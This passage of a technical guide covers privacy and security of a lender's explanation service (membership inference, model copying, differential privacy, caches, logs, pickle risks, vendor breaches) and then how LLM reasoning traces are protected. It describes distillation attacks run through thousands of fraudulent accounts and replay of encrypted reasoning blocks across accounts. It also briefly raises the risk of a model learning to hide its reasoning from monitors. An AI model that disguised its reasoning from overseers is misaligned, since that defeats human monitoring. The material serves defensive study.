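The biggest change is for the broker, who sees an explanation only if the applicant shares it. The right to an explanation belongs to the person the decision affects, so the lender can send it to the applicant alone. A rival with a broker account can then no longer collect explanations of made-up cases, because an invented applicant can't pass an identity check. This is less convenient for honest brokers, who have to ask their clients for the reasons. The rival can still work out the approval rule from about 24 decisions, so this measure protects applicants' privacy more than the secrecy of the lender's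 simple model.

An auditor looking for unfair treatment needs the exact numbers, because a ranked list might look the same for men and women even if women lose an average of four points more for time at their address. The auditor rarely needs to take individual reports away, so the lender can let the auditor run tests on the lender's computers and leave with averages for each group. Engineers can do most of their work on invented applicants, since a fault in the explainer will usually show up there too.

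### What the technical defences cover

Restricting the content still leaves explanations for an attacker to study. Oksuz and colleagues compared the technical defences and found none that protects everything:

| Defence | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training with differential privacy | Past borrowers' training records | Applicants' facts, separate reference data, the model |
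| Private explanations | Reference data | Applicants' facts, the model |
| Private counterfactuals | The model, when someone copies it from counterfactuals | Explanations the attacker computes, other kinds of explanation |
| Clipping, masking and noise | Past borrowers, without a guarantee | Copying and reconstruction, unless tests show otherwise |
| Altered confidence scores | Past borrowers, against attacks that use scores | The explanation |
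| Query limits | The model, against repeated requests | Leaked reports, attacks that need few requests or use many accounts |

A claim that an explainer "preserves privacy" is incomplete unless it specifies whose data the defence protects and which route of leakage it covers. The applicant's own facts are the hardest to protect, because a useful explanation of the applicant's case has to depend on them. Oksuz and colleagues list a formal privacy guarantee for the record being explained as an open problem.

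### Differential privacy and its budget

Oksuz and colleagues consider differentially private training the strongest general protection for training records. They report that in Liu and colleagues' tests, practical settings weakened membership inference but could also substantially damage both the model and its explanations. In *DeepLeak*, this training reduced the image models' performance by 2.5% to 10% at an epsilon of 8 to 10, where the formal guarantee is very weak. The attacks still became much weaker in most cases, so the guarantee and the measured leakage need to be reported separately.

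Patel and colleagues developed a separate method to protect reference data, such as the 100 past borrowers' records that the lender's explainer reads each time. The method adds noise to the training steps that fit the small local model serving as the explanation, and adapts those steps to use as little epsilon as possible.

Each such explanation still uses some. Suppose the lender releases explanations at an epsilon of 0.5. Each one allows a reference record to change the probability of what an attacker sees by a factor of about 1.65. An attacker who collects 20 explanations can combine them, and the factors multiply:

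exp(0.5)²⁰ = exp(20 × 0.5) = exp(10) ≈ 22,000

The epsilons therefore add up under a rule called basic composition, so twenty releases at 0.5 total 10. More refined accounting can give a lower total, mainly when there are many releases with a very small epsilon. The total applies to the past borrowers in the reference data, so it grows even if each explanation goes to a different applicant, and a lender that refuses 100 people a day would reach 10 by mid-morning.

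The lender would do better to use its epsilon once, on the four averages, which are all its explainer needs because the model is a weighted sum. Suppose the lender has 20,000 past borrowers and caps incomes at £200,000. Replacing one borrower can then change the average income by at most £10. Random noise with a typical size of £20 gives an epsilon of 10 / 20 = 0.5 and shifts an applicant's income attribution by less than a tenth of a point. With only 100 reference records, replacing one person could change the average by £2,000, so the same protection would need £4,000 of noise, which would shift the attribution by 16 points.

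Together, the four averages use an epsilon of 2. The lender can then use them in any number of explanations without further privacy loss, because calculations on a differentially private result can't weaken its guarantee. More complicated models need whole reference records. The lender could generate artificial records under differential privacy, but they would be less accurate than the four averages.

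Ezzeddine and colleagues built differential privacy into the program that generates counterfactuals and then tried to copy the model. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the private counterfactuals remained somewhat useful but lowered the copies' agreement with the original towards the level reached without any counterfactuals. This protection is a side effect of the noise, since differential privacy does not guarantee that a model stays secret.

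### Clipping, masking and noise

*DeepLeak*, from January 2026, tested measures that don't require retraining the model. Clipping sets an upper and lower limit on the numbers in an explanation so that extreme values don't stand out. Masking replaces weak values with zero, and noise adds a random amount to each number. The researchers applied these measures to five explanation methods that have no settings. For the other ten, they searched for settings that leaked less, such as dividing a picture into fewer segments for SHAP. *DeepLeak* reports that leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their utility on average.

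The table shows the share of members found at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. ProtoDash shows typical examples from a dataset, and Anchors gives conditions sufficient for the decision.

| Method and pictures | Default settings | After *DeepLeak*'s changes | After private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, CIFAR-100 | 11.8% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
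| LIME, traffic signs | 21.5% | 0.13% | 18.5% |
| Integrated gradients, traffic signs | 43.5% | 15.9% | 0.39% |
| ProtoDash, CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 0% | 13.8% |
| Anchors, CIFAR-100 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 62.3% |

Private training barely reduced leakage from ProtoDash, probably because ProtoDash takes its examples straight from a dataset, which private training does not protect. Even with *DeepLeak*'s own changes, Anchors exposed a fifth of members, so a large percentage reduction can still leave a serious leak.

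The default figures may exaggerate the problem. When the researchers first trained their attack on members and non-members from the same source, it found only 0.07% to 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10. It found 0.95% to 10.38% after they took the non-members from a different source, so the attack may partly be detecting differences between the two sources. The researchers also reported the best result from 20 random starting points, which is a sensible way to look for the worst case but a poor estimate of what a typical attacker would achieve.

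The 3.3% is harder to accept as a measure of what users lose. *DeepLeak* measures utility by stability, meaning how little the explanation changes when the picture changes slightly. An explainer that returned the same picture to everyone would score perfectly. On traffic signs, adding noise to saliency maps improved their stability score by 88%, although random noise can hardly have made the maps more informative. *DeepLeak* also considered measuring how well explanations match the model's behaviour, but the values varied too much between methods. For the lender, a better test would be whether applicants who read the altered explanation can still pick the change that gets them approved.

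In that test, noise alone cut the share of members found through saliency maps from 5.48% to 0.13%, and all three measures together cut it to zero. The lender could start with noise and add the others only if its own tests show a benefit.

Noise has a well-known weakness, which is that an attacker can average it away. Suppose the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 points to each attribution. A thief with one noisy report would be wrong about the applicant's income by about £5,000. If the portal adds fresh noise each time someone opens the report, the thief can open it 100 times and take the average. The standard deviation of an average of n independent values is the original divided by √n:

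20 / √100 = 2

The error falls tenfold, to about £500. The lender can prevent this by generating the noise once for each case, saving the noisy report and returning the same copy every time. It also has to reuse the noise when someone resubmits the application with £1 more income, or the thief could collect new copies that way.

### Two defences that failed

MemGuard defends against membership inference by slightly altering a model's confidence scores. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Liu and colleagues attacked a service that used MemGuard but also returned explanations. The attack still scored an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 with LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods, because MemGuard did not alter the explanations.

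The lender could make the same mistake more directly by hiding the score but still sending exact attributions. Anyone could then add them to the average score of 600 to recover the applicant's 530. Removing one of the four attributions while still showing the score wouldn't help, because subtraction would recover the missing one. A test has to give the attacker everything the service returns together.

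The other failure involved extraction. Yan and colleagues tested whether slightly changing each explanation, using a standard technique for fooling image classifiers, would stop someone from training a copy of the model on it. The copy's accuracy changed by 0.49 percentage points on pictures of house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. An explanation can look different to a person and still keep the overall pattern that a copy learns from. Neither result rules out altering outputs as a defence, but a lender needs evidence that it works against the particular attack it is worried about. XRand, for instance, randomises feature attributions to hinder attackers who plant backdoors, but Oksuz and colleagues found no published test of it against copying or membership inference.

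### Query limits

Limiting requests is the simplest defence against copying, and the easiest to get round. Suppose the lender lowers its limit from 50 to 20 explained applications per account per day. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would take one account 50 days. With 50 accounts, it takes one day:

1,000 / 20 = 50

Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person poses as many. Oksuz and colleagues add that copying a model from counterfactuals can take so few queries that the traffic looks like ordinary use, and software that looks for suspicious patterns may therefore miss it.

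A limit works better if the lender ties it to something hard to fake. If the lender explains each decision only to an applicant whose identity it has checked, getting 1,000 explanations requires 1,000 real people or 1,000 false identities. An honest broker with 60 clients in a day can still serve them all, whereas a limit of 20 per account would leave 40 of them waiting.

Even a well-designed request limit doesn't prevent attacks that use leaked reports or the published decision tree. It also doesn't stop a membership attack that needs one request per person, because any limit that allows each applicant an explanation also allows that request.

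### What protection costs the applicant

A noisy attribution may still rank the reasons roughly correctly, but a noisy counterfactual can harm people by giving them the wrong target. Suppose the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of £2,000 to the refused applicant's threshold of £44,500. Half of the applicants in that position would get a figure that is too low. Some would work extra for a year, reapply with the income the lender named and be refused again.

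The lender could add £4,000 to every figure, so that only about 2% of them fall short. The typical applicant would then hear that they needed £48,500, and some who could have reached £44,500 would give up. The lender can't add strong noise and still give honest targets, so it should protect counterfactuals mainly by restricting who receives them and how many.

Changes to the model can cause similar problems even when the explanation contains no noise. Oksuz and colleagues cite a warning from Pawelczyk and colleagues that private training may shift the decision boundary and make recourse harder to act on. If the lender retrains its model between an applicant's first and second applications, the applicant's target may no longer be right. The lender could promise to honour a counterfactual for six months, or state that the figure applies only to the current model.

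Ranked reasons have a drawback too, because they don't show which factors the applicant can change. The refused applicant would see late payments at the top of the list, though these can't be undone. Debt would come third, but an applicant with savings could pay off £10,000 tomorrow and be approved. Without a counterfactual, that applicant would have reason to think they must wait for years.

### The case for telling everyone everything

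The lender could instead publish its whole model. The formula fits on one line:

score = 510 + 4 × income − 5 × debt − 30 × late payments + 3 × years at address

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and a score of 580 is a pass. Applicants could test as many changes as they liked at home before applying, and get exact answers. The lender would no longer need an explainer that reads customers' records, or a store of detailed attribution reports that someone could steal. It would still have to give each refused applicant a plain account of the decision, because the Court of Justice does not accept an algorithm alone as an explanation.

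A broker can also recover the lender's model from five scores, so secrecy protects it less than it appears to. Secrecy mostly hides the rule from first-time applicants, since brokers with hundreds of cases learn it through experience. Publishing the model would let journalists and researchers check it for unfairness without the lender's permission.

The main objection to publishing the weights is that applicants who lie would know exactly how much to exaggerate. The lender can catch lies about income by checking documents, which it needs to do anyway. The objection is stronger for a fraud detector, because its features are often signs of fraud that criminals can easily avoid once they know them. Publication also makes old reports more dangerous, because a thief who has exact attributions and the published weights needs only the averages to work out the facts behind them. The lender should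 therefore delete as many of those reports as it can before it publishes.

The argument for publishing the model weakens as models grow. A neural network with hundreds of features may have memorised details of individual borrowers, and publishing it would let anyone run membership attacks without limit. Few applicants could understand it. For a model as small as the lender's, it is probably better to publish the full rule and disclose very little about individuals, unless keeping the formula from rivals is worth more to the lender than the evidence suggests. With a large model, the lender would have to give different recipients different explanations and test what each recipient could learn from them.

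## Securing the explanation service, its data stores and its suppliers

Sending applicants ranked reasons instead of exact attributions improves security only if the attributions don't leak elsewhere. The explainer still computes them, and copies may remain in the cache, the report store, the logs and outside vendors' files. Someone who breaks into any of these could read the attributions without knowing anything about machine learning. Oksuz and colleagues class stored explanation reports as sensitive data in their own right, so the lender should protect each report as carefully as the loan file it is based on.

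### The explainer's access

The lender's explainer can query the model without limit and read 100 past borrowers' records. An explainer that uses gradients would also need access to the model's internals. An attacker who takes over the explainer gets all of this access and can copy the model without being restricted to 50 applications a day.

The explainer should have its own account, not shared with the portal or the engineers. It needs permission to call one model, read one reference file and write finished explanations to the report store. It doesn't need to read other reports, open loan files or change the model. Network rules should let only the portal's server contact the explainer and should stop the explainer from connecting to the internet, so that malicious code inside it can't easily send data out.

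Live and scheduled explanations need separate accounts, as Amazon's SageMaker Clarify shows. For a live request, the explainer runs beside the model and calls it directly. According to AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify*, a scheduled job can create a temporary copy of the model to query (a "shadow endpoint"), then reads a whole dataset from storage and computes the attributions for each record. It then deletes the copy and saves the results to storage. If both ran under one account, a flaw in the live explainer could expose the entire dataset.

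Counting model calls is a simple way to spot misuse. An exact explanation takes about 1,500 calls, so a lender that refuses 100 people a day should see about 150,000 calls a day. If the count doubles while refusals stay the same, another person or program is using the explainer's account.

### Replacing the reference records

The explainer may not need real people's records. AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* suggests comparing each case with an average record, made from the mean or median of each numeric field and the most common value of each categorical field. For the lender's weighted sum, the explainer needs only the averages, so the lender can delete the 100 real records from the explainer.

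With other models, the choice of reference data changes the explanation. Suppose a new model takes 60 points from anyone with more than £20,000 of debt, and ten of the 100 reference borrowers owe more than that. An applicant who owes £25,000 loses 60 points compared with an average borrower who owes £10,000. Compared with all 100 records, the applicant loses 54 points, because those borrowers lose six points on average. Both figures are correct, but the lender has to use one method consistently and tell the auditor which one.

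If the customer supplies no reference data, Clarify makes some by sorting the input dataset into groups of similar records and using the centre of each group. The centre of a large group describes nobody in particular, but a past borrower with an income of £900,000 might end up in a group alone, and the centre of that group is that person's record. The lender should count the people in each group and merge the small ones. If it generates artificial records instead, it should check that none of them matches a real borrower.

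### When explanations overload the model

Suppose the lender replaces its weighted sum with a neural network that uses ten features. AWS's *Synthetic dataset* gives the number of model evaluations that Clarify needs for one explanation:

evaluations = reference records × feature combinations

Ten features have 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 combinations in which the explainer knows some features but not all. The lender limits the explainer to 200 of them and keeps 100 reference records. One explanation then takes 200 × 100 = 20,000 evaluations, and 50 requests a second demand a million evaluations every second. Other settings give very different loads:

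| Features | Combinations | Reference records | Evaluations per explanation | Per second, at 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 (the lender's limit) | 100 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1,022 (Clarify's default) | 100 | 102,200 | 5,110,000 |
| 20 | 2,088 (Clarify's default) | 100 | 208,800 | 10,440,000 |
| 10 | 200 (the lender's limit) | 1 average record | 200 | 10,000 |

If the lender's servers can run 200,000 evaluations a second, they can finish ten explanations a second, and the other 40 requests that arrive each second join a queue. After a minute, 2,400 requests are waiting, and the last of them will wait four minutes. AWS warns that the explainer may not finish a large calculation before the request times out. Users who see an error will probably try again, which adds to the queue. If the same servers score new applications, the lender also stops making decisions.

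A daily limit on each account doesn't prevent a long queue of requests. Fifty accounts could each send one request a second for 50 seconds and stay within a limit of 50 a day. A cloud service that adds servers automatically would shorten the queue, but the lender would pay for the extra servers.

The lender refuses only about 100 people a day, so it does not need to compute explanations at anything near this rate. It can compute each one once, shortly after the decision, on a separate copy of the model. That takes two million evaluations a day, or ten seconds of work for these servers. When an applicant asks for the explanation, the portal returns the saved one. A burst of requests then adds little computation, and a fault in the explainer delays explanations but not decisions. A growing queue or a run of timeouts is the earliest sign of trouble.

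### Caches that serve the wrong person

A cache can show one applicant's explanation to another without any attack. If every applicant opens their explanation at the same web address, and a cache between the portal and the browser identifies pages by address alone, the second applicant to visit will see the first one's reasons.

The lender should mark explanation pages so that browsers and outside caches don't store them. Its own cache should file each explanation under the account, the case and the model version together. The portal also has to check who is asking before it looks in the cache, because a check that runs only when the explainer runs would be skipped for cached explanations.

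Caching explanations by the applicant's facts would save some computing, because two people with identical facts get identical attributions. But a fast reply would then reveal that somebody with exactly those facts had already applied. Anyone who knew a neighbour's income, debts, late payments and years at the address could enter them and use the response time to judge whether the neighbour had applied.

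Testers can check for both faults with two invented applicants. They open the first applicant's explanation, then log in as the second applicant and try to open the same explanation. Then they submit the first applicant's facts from the second account and compare the response time with that of a new case.

### Reports, links and backups

The report store is worth more to a thief than any single mailbox. An applicant who sees the number 10452 in their report's web address may try 10453, so the store has to check, on every request, that the report belongs to the person asking. Complaints staff should be able to open an applicant's report only while that applicant has an open complaint.

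The lender can email a link to the report instead of attaching it. An attachment stays in the mailbox for years, where someone who breaks into the mailbox later can read it, but a link that expires after a week will no longer work. The link should lead to a sign-in page, because anyone who has it can use it until it expires. A single-use link may stop working before the applicant opens it, because some email security software opens links to check them.

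The longer the lender keeps reports, the more a thief can take. At 100 reports a day, the lender would hold 36,500 if it kept them for a year and 3,000 if it kept them for 30 days. It may need the attributions as evidence for a complaint that arrives much later, but it can recompute them from the loan file instead of storing them, as long as it has kept the model version, the reference data and the explainer's settings, including the seed for any random sampling.

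Deleting a report from the store leaves copies in backups. To address this, the lender can encrypt each report with its own key and keep the keys in a separate system. Once the lender destroys a key and every backup of it, nobody can read any encrypted copy of that report. This doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded in readable form.

Explanation tools can also leave files behind when a customer stops using them. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, and its *Clarify availability change* lists the files that remain in a customer's storage, including a spreadsheet file with the SHAP values of individual records. AWS leaves customers to decide whether to keep or delete these files, and a lender that switches to another tool could easily forget them.

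### Logs

Software often copies whole requests and responses into its logs to help engineers find faults. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz examined the public websites of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. One table held over a million log entries, which included users' chats and secret access keys in plain text. The database also accepted commands, which might have let an attacker read other files on the server. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported it.

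Wiz avoided intrusive queries, and its account gives no evidence that anybody else took the data. In a larger exposure in October 2026, the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, in an open storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access. Both cases involved chats rather than credit explanations, but a log that stores complete responses would also capture the lender's attributions.

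The lender's logs should record the case number, the time, the model version and whether the request succeeded, but not the contents. Replacing personal data with a hash (a fixed-length code computed from the data), as some engineers do, offers little protection here. If there are 200 plausible values for income, 100 for debts, ten for late payments and 50 for years at the address, there are only ten million possible combinations. A laptop can hash all of them in seconds and find the one that matches. A random case number can't be reversed this way because it isn't computed from the applicant's data.

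To test the logs after each software update, the lender can submit an application for an invented person with an income of £31,417, then search the logs for that figure. The lender should also search for −26.332, the attribution this income produces, because a log may contain the explanation without the application.

### Explanations from the wrong model

An explanation can be wrong for a decision if it is computed from a different model than the one that made the decision, even if it describes that other model correctly. Suppose the lender refuses the applicant on Monday, introduces a new model on Tuesday and uses it to compute the explanation on Wednesday. The new model gives more weight to income and less to late payments, but the average past borrower still scores 600.

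| | Model that made the decision | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of income | +4 per £1,000 | +5 per £1,000 |
| Weight of late payments | −30 each | −20 each |
| Income attribution | −24 | −30 |
| Debt attribution | −10 | −10 |
| Late payments attribution | −30 | −20 |
| Address attribution | −6 | −6 |
| Score | 530 | 534 |
| Main reason for refusal | Late payments | Income |
| Income needed for approval | £44,500 | £41,200 |

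If the lender used its new model to explain the old model's decision, the applicant would receive the wrong main reason. The Court of Justice requires a description of the procedure the company actually applied, so the reasons have to come from the model that made the decision. The lender should base advice about reapplying on the new model, which it will use for the next application, and state that it has done so.

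SHAP makes this mistake easy to detect, because the attributions and the average must add up to the score. Here they come to 600 − 66 = 534, but the recorded score is 530. Two different models can occasionally give an applicant the same score, so the lender should also store the model version with each decision and block the explainer from running on any other version.

Saving the explanation when the decision is made avoids the problem, and Clarify makes this possible by returning the decision and explanation in one response. But some Clarify endpoints host several models, and according to AWS, each request to them has to specify which model to use. An outdated setting in the lender's portal could then produce an explanation from last year's model.

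### Libraries and saved explainers

Most organisations use an explainer that somebody else wrote. Since closing Clarify to new customers, AWS has directed them to the SHAP library, which Clarify uses, and to MLflow, a tool for storing models and tracking their results. A lender that runs the library itself also has to update and configure it.

Loading a saved explainer file can run malicious code, because many Python tools save files in pickle, a format that can contain executable instructions. *Serialization and memory-mapped loading*, the guide to the widely used saving tool joblib, warns that loading an untrusted file is equivalent to running untrusted code. MLflow now offers safer formats for several kinds of model, but its *Pickle-Free Model format* states that saved SHAP explainers still use pickle. Anyone who can replace the lender's explainer file can therefore run their own code,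 with all of the explainer's access, the next time the service starts.

MLflow can be set to refuse models that run their own code, but it loads them by default. An older setting blocks only pickle files. HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2026) describes a flaw that lets a model's configuration file name code for MLflow to run. The attack doesn't need a pickle file, so the older setting wouldn't protect a lender from it. HiddenLayer rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10.

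Turning on the newer setting usually stops saved SHAP explainers from loading too. Instead of saving the explainer, the lender can build a new one each time the service starts, from reference data stored in a plain table and a model saved in one of the safer formats. If it needs a saved file, it should sign the file when creating it and verify the signature before loading, because any code in the file runs during loading.

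Software that scans files for malicious code is a useful extra check, but it misses some malicious files. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71342* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that versions of the scanner picklescan before 0.0.30 failed to detect one type of malicious pickle file.

Saved explainers also give engineers a reason to put off security updates. Seldon's *Saving and loading* strongly recommends loading an explainer with the same versions of Python and its libraries that were used to save it, to avoid bugs. A team that keeps the same versions for years will be running software with known flaws. It would be better to rebuild the explainer after each update, run the old and new ones on the same 100 invented applicants, and investigate any attribution that changes.

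### Dashboards

A dashboard that lets engineers compare attributions may also let them browse individual applicants' cases. The lender can show averages by default and require a fault report before anyone opens an individual case. The dashboard should accept connections only from the lender's own network, since its login checks can fail. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2651* describes a missing permission check in the part of MLflow that serves stored files, which put the files' secrecy and integrity at risk. The flaw has a severity of 9.0 and was fixed in version 3.10.0.

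An attacker who exploits a fault in a dashboard to change stored files may be able to replace a saved explainer and take control of the explanation service. To prevent this, the dashboard's account should have no write access to the folder from which the explainer loads its files. If an explainer file changes on a day with no update, that is a strong sign of tampering.

### Vendors that store traces

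Companies that run language models often send a record of each step, called a trace, to an outside monitoring service. Besides the model's written reasoning, traces can include the user's question, the model's instructions and the results of database searches. LangChain's LangSmith is one such service. Miggo Security, which found a serious flaw in it in 2025, says LangSmith handles nearly a billion events a day.

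The flaw was in a feature that let developers choose which server LangSmith's web page contacted. The page accepted any server named in a link. If a logged-in user opened a malicious link, or visited a website that loaded one in the background, the browser sent the user's login token to the attacker. The attacker could then use the token for five minutes to read the user's traces or change the account. MITRE's *LangSmith Studio has URL Parameter Injection Vulnerability that Enables Token Theft* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.5 and notes that an attacker could repeat the attack to get a new token.

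Miggo Security reported the flaw on 1 December 2025. By 20 December, LangChain had fixed both its hosted service and the version that customers run themselves, so that the page contacts only servers the customer has approved. LangChain found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The fix protected all hosted customers at once, but those running their own copy had to install an update.

In June 2025, researchers disclosed an unrelated flaw in LangSmith that LangChain had already fixed, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaw had let anyone publish an AI agent in LangSmith's public library with a hidden setting that sent its users' prompts and access keys through the publisher's server. LangChain had added warnings within eight days of hearing about it. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* quotes a LangChain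 statement that the flaw affected only people who chose to use malicious public prompts.

Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports two attacks in October 2026 on Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first, a criminal group took billing details and access credentials. In the second, attackers broke into a cloud provider that Fireworks used and went from there to its development machines, where they reached datasets and other AI data. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, a workplace software company that used Fireworks, and that most of the transcripts could not be attributed. Transcripts without names are less useful to a thief, but a company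 may also find it harder to warn the people who wrote them.

Vendors may hold keys as well as data. Braintrust, which helps companies test and monitor AI models, discovered in May 2026 that someone had got into one of its cloud accounts. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company told customers to replace the keys that connect their systems to AI models. A stolen key lets an attacker use the model at the customer's expense, and possibly do more. OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes a weakness in LangSmith's software for customers. An attacker with a company's LangSmith key could alter its saved prompts to send the company's model traffic through the attacker's server.

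These incidents show that the security of a vendor and its suppliers can matter as much as the customer's own. They can't be used to estimate how often such leaks happen, because companies rarely publicise periods without incidents.

The lender can best protect its data by sending less of it to the vendor. The vendor needs only average attributions to check whether the model has begun to rely on different features. With 700 explained cases a week, the lender would send four averages instead of 2,800 individual numbers. Miggo Security also recommends removing sensitive data before it reaches the monitoring service, partly because traces often keep raw details even when the service offers to hide them. The contract should name the vendor's own suppliers, set deletion dates and require prompt notice of a break-in. If the vendor can't list the data it holds about one invented applicant, the lender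 has little reason to believe the vendor can delete that data.

### What ETSI's documents require

The ETSI specification on explicability and transparency requires a named party to be responsible for each piece of data and each processing step. It also supports least privilege (giving each user or program only the access it needs) and least persistence (keeping that access no longer than necessary). ETSI warns that recording every decision in detail could overload a system, and prefers a clear rationale to an exhaustive record.

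Its data rules mostly concern integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the data without permission, whether in storage, on the network or during processing. A recipient should also be able to check where the data came from and whether the sender had authority to share it. These checks would catch a thief who altered a report, but not one who only copied it.

The specification's annex on threats covers only model extraction. It omits membership inference and leaked reports or caches, and it sets no rules for who may receive an explanation. A lender could follow it fully and still email exact attributions to every broker.

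ETSI's separate baseline security requirements for AI systems, also from 2025, cover more of the ordinary security work, including tracking AI assets, checking suppliers, monitoring systems, planning for incidents and disposing of data safely. They also recommend testing whether a system's outputs let people work out private details of the model or its training data, which applies to explanations because they are outputs. But they don't treat a stored explanation as a separate asset, so the lender itself has to add its report store, cache and explainer files to its asset inventory.

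### Watching for stolen reports

Theft is hardest to notice when the thief is a member of staff who has permission to open reports. An alarm set at 200 reports a day would miss someone who took 20 a day, or more than 7,000 a year. The lender can instead match every opened report to a complaint, an audit or a recorded fault, and ask the member of staff about any report without a match, however few they have opened.

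Planted reports help to catch outsiders. The lender can add ten reports about invented people to a store of 3,000. Nobody has a reason to open them, so any access should raise an alarm. A thief who copies 100 reports at random has about a 29% chance of copying at least one planted report, and a thief who copies 500 has about an 84% chance. The lender can also give each invented applicant a working email address, because a message to that address suggests that somebody is using stolen data.

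### After a leak

If a thief uses a complaints officer's password to open 240 reports over a weekend, the lender should disable the account, end its open sessions and cancel any unexpired links. Changing the password may not be enough, because a login token can keep working afterwards. If the account could reach any keys, the lender should replace those too. It should also save copies of the relevant logs before they are deleted on the usual schedule.

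Next, the lender has to find out whose reports the thief saw. If the store logs each report opened, the lender can identify the 240 that the thief saw. If it logs only the officer's sign-in, the lender has to assume that the thief saw all 3,000. Under the GDPR, the lender normally has 72 hours after discovering a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A week-long search of the logs would be too slow, so the lender should practise searching them beforehand.

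The lender can work out what the thief learned by running the reconstruction attack on copies of the stolen reports. If the attack recovers applicants' incomes and debts, the lender should write to tell them that the thief may know these figures. A letter that mentions only "technical data about your decision" would leave them unprepared for a fraudster who quotes their exact debts on the phone. The lender's staff should also stop accepting these figures as proof of a caller's identity.

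Replacing the model after the leak would do little to protect the applicants. A thief who has the refused applicant's old income attribution of −24, but can study only the new model, which gives five points per £1,000, would calculate an income of 38 − 24 / 5 = 33.2, or £33,200. That is close to the true figure of £32,000. Withholding scores and exact attributions for invented applications would help more, provided the thief hasn't already collected them. The lender can check for this by searching its records for pairs of unusual applications that would have revealed the old weights.

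The lender can ask websites and known recipients to delete the stolen reports, but it can't check that they have destroyed every copy. It has more control over the reports the thief didn't reach. After saving what the investigation needs, it can delete the attributions it has no reason to keep, so that a second thief would find fewer.

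## Protecting the written reasoning of language models

Suppose the lender adds a chat assistant to answer applicants' questions about their refusals. The lender rents the assistant's language model from a large AI company, the provider, and reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. The model writes out its reasoning before each reply, and the provider charges for both. While working, the model can read the applicant's loan file and the lender's private instructions, which might tell it not to discuss a certain broker, because fraud staff are investigating him.

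The reasoning trace is the fullest account an applicant could get of how the model produced a reply. It can show which facts the model looked at, which ideas it dropped and where a mistake began. It doesn't explain the refusal, which comes from the scoring model, and it can reveal the investigation to the applicant.

### Why copyists want the reasoning

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is a kind of model extraction.

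A reasoning trace shows a student model how the teacher model broke the problem down, what it tried and how it corrected itself, so the student can learn the method as well as the conclusion, which is all the reply shows. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, discusses why exact traces need protection. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in the company's comparison, students learned coding and defensive security better from exact traces than from summaries.

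In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which could pass for ordinary use. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

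### Summaries and encrypted blocks

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users summaries and kept the full reasoning hidden. Anthropic and Google now hide theirs too. They do this to prevent copying and to keep harmful content from users. Developers train models to keep dangerous information out of their replies, but many avoid training the reasoning in the same way, because a model might learn to disguise its thinking from the people who monitor it. The reasoning can therefore contain dangerous information that the reply leaves out. In one example from *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), a model's reply advised manufacturers on making cars harder to steal, while its hidden reasoning went through the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

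A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, for instance after looking up an applicant's file. Many APIs treat every request as separate, and some customers ask the provider not to keep any of their data. Instead of storing the reasoning themselves, providers therefore give the customer's software an encrypted copy to store and send back. The provider then decrypts it for the model.

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, which does two jobs. Encryption scrambles the text so that only someone with the secret key can read it. Authentication adds a tag, a short code computed from the key and the scrambled text:

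tag = T(key, scrambled text)

If anyone changes a single character of the block, the tag no longer matches and the provider rejects it. The tag proves that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't prove that the block belongs to the person who is now sending it. For that, the calculation has to include the context:

tag = T(key, scrambled text, account, conversation, model)

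The provider then recomputes the tag using the account, conversation and model of the current request, so a block from anywhere else fails the check. Most providers' blocks lacked this protection. A lender would make the same mistake if it put an unforgeable stamp on its loan approval letters but left out the applicant's name, because its branches would then pay whoever brought in a letter.

### From a weekend project to a working attack

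The cryptographer Matthew Green spent a weekend testing blocks of encrypted reasoning and published the results in May 2026 in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. OpenAI and Anthropic both rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones in other conversations and from other accounts. Green concluded that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. Anyone who obtained such a key could read every block encrypted with it.

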